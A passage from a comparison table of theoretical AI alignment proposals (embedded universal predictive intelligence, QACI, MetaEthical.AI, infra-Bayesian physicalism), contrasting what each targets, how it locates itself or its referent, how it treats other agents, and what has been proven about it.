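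| Embedded universal predictive intelligence | Rewards in the percepts | Its actions are part of each hypothesis, in fixed positions | They may resemble the agent and predict it | Predictions converge if the true universe has positive weight; suitable classes exist |
| QACI | Whatever the counterfactual answer specifies | Finds a file that the person read and one that she wrote | None, so hostile ones may forge an answer | None about finding the right file |
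| MetaEthical.AI | What the brain's concepts refer to | Takes brains from a complete causal model | People have brains that match a decision algorithm | None about attributing the right values |
| Infra-Bayesian physicalism | Which computations run, and what programs output | Finds its own source code among the running programs | None, since they are programs too; agreement with them is a conjecture | Properties of the bridge transform for finite sets; equivalence with Cartesian agents in certain cases; no regret bounds |
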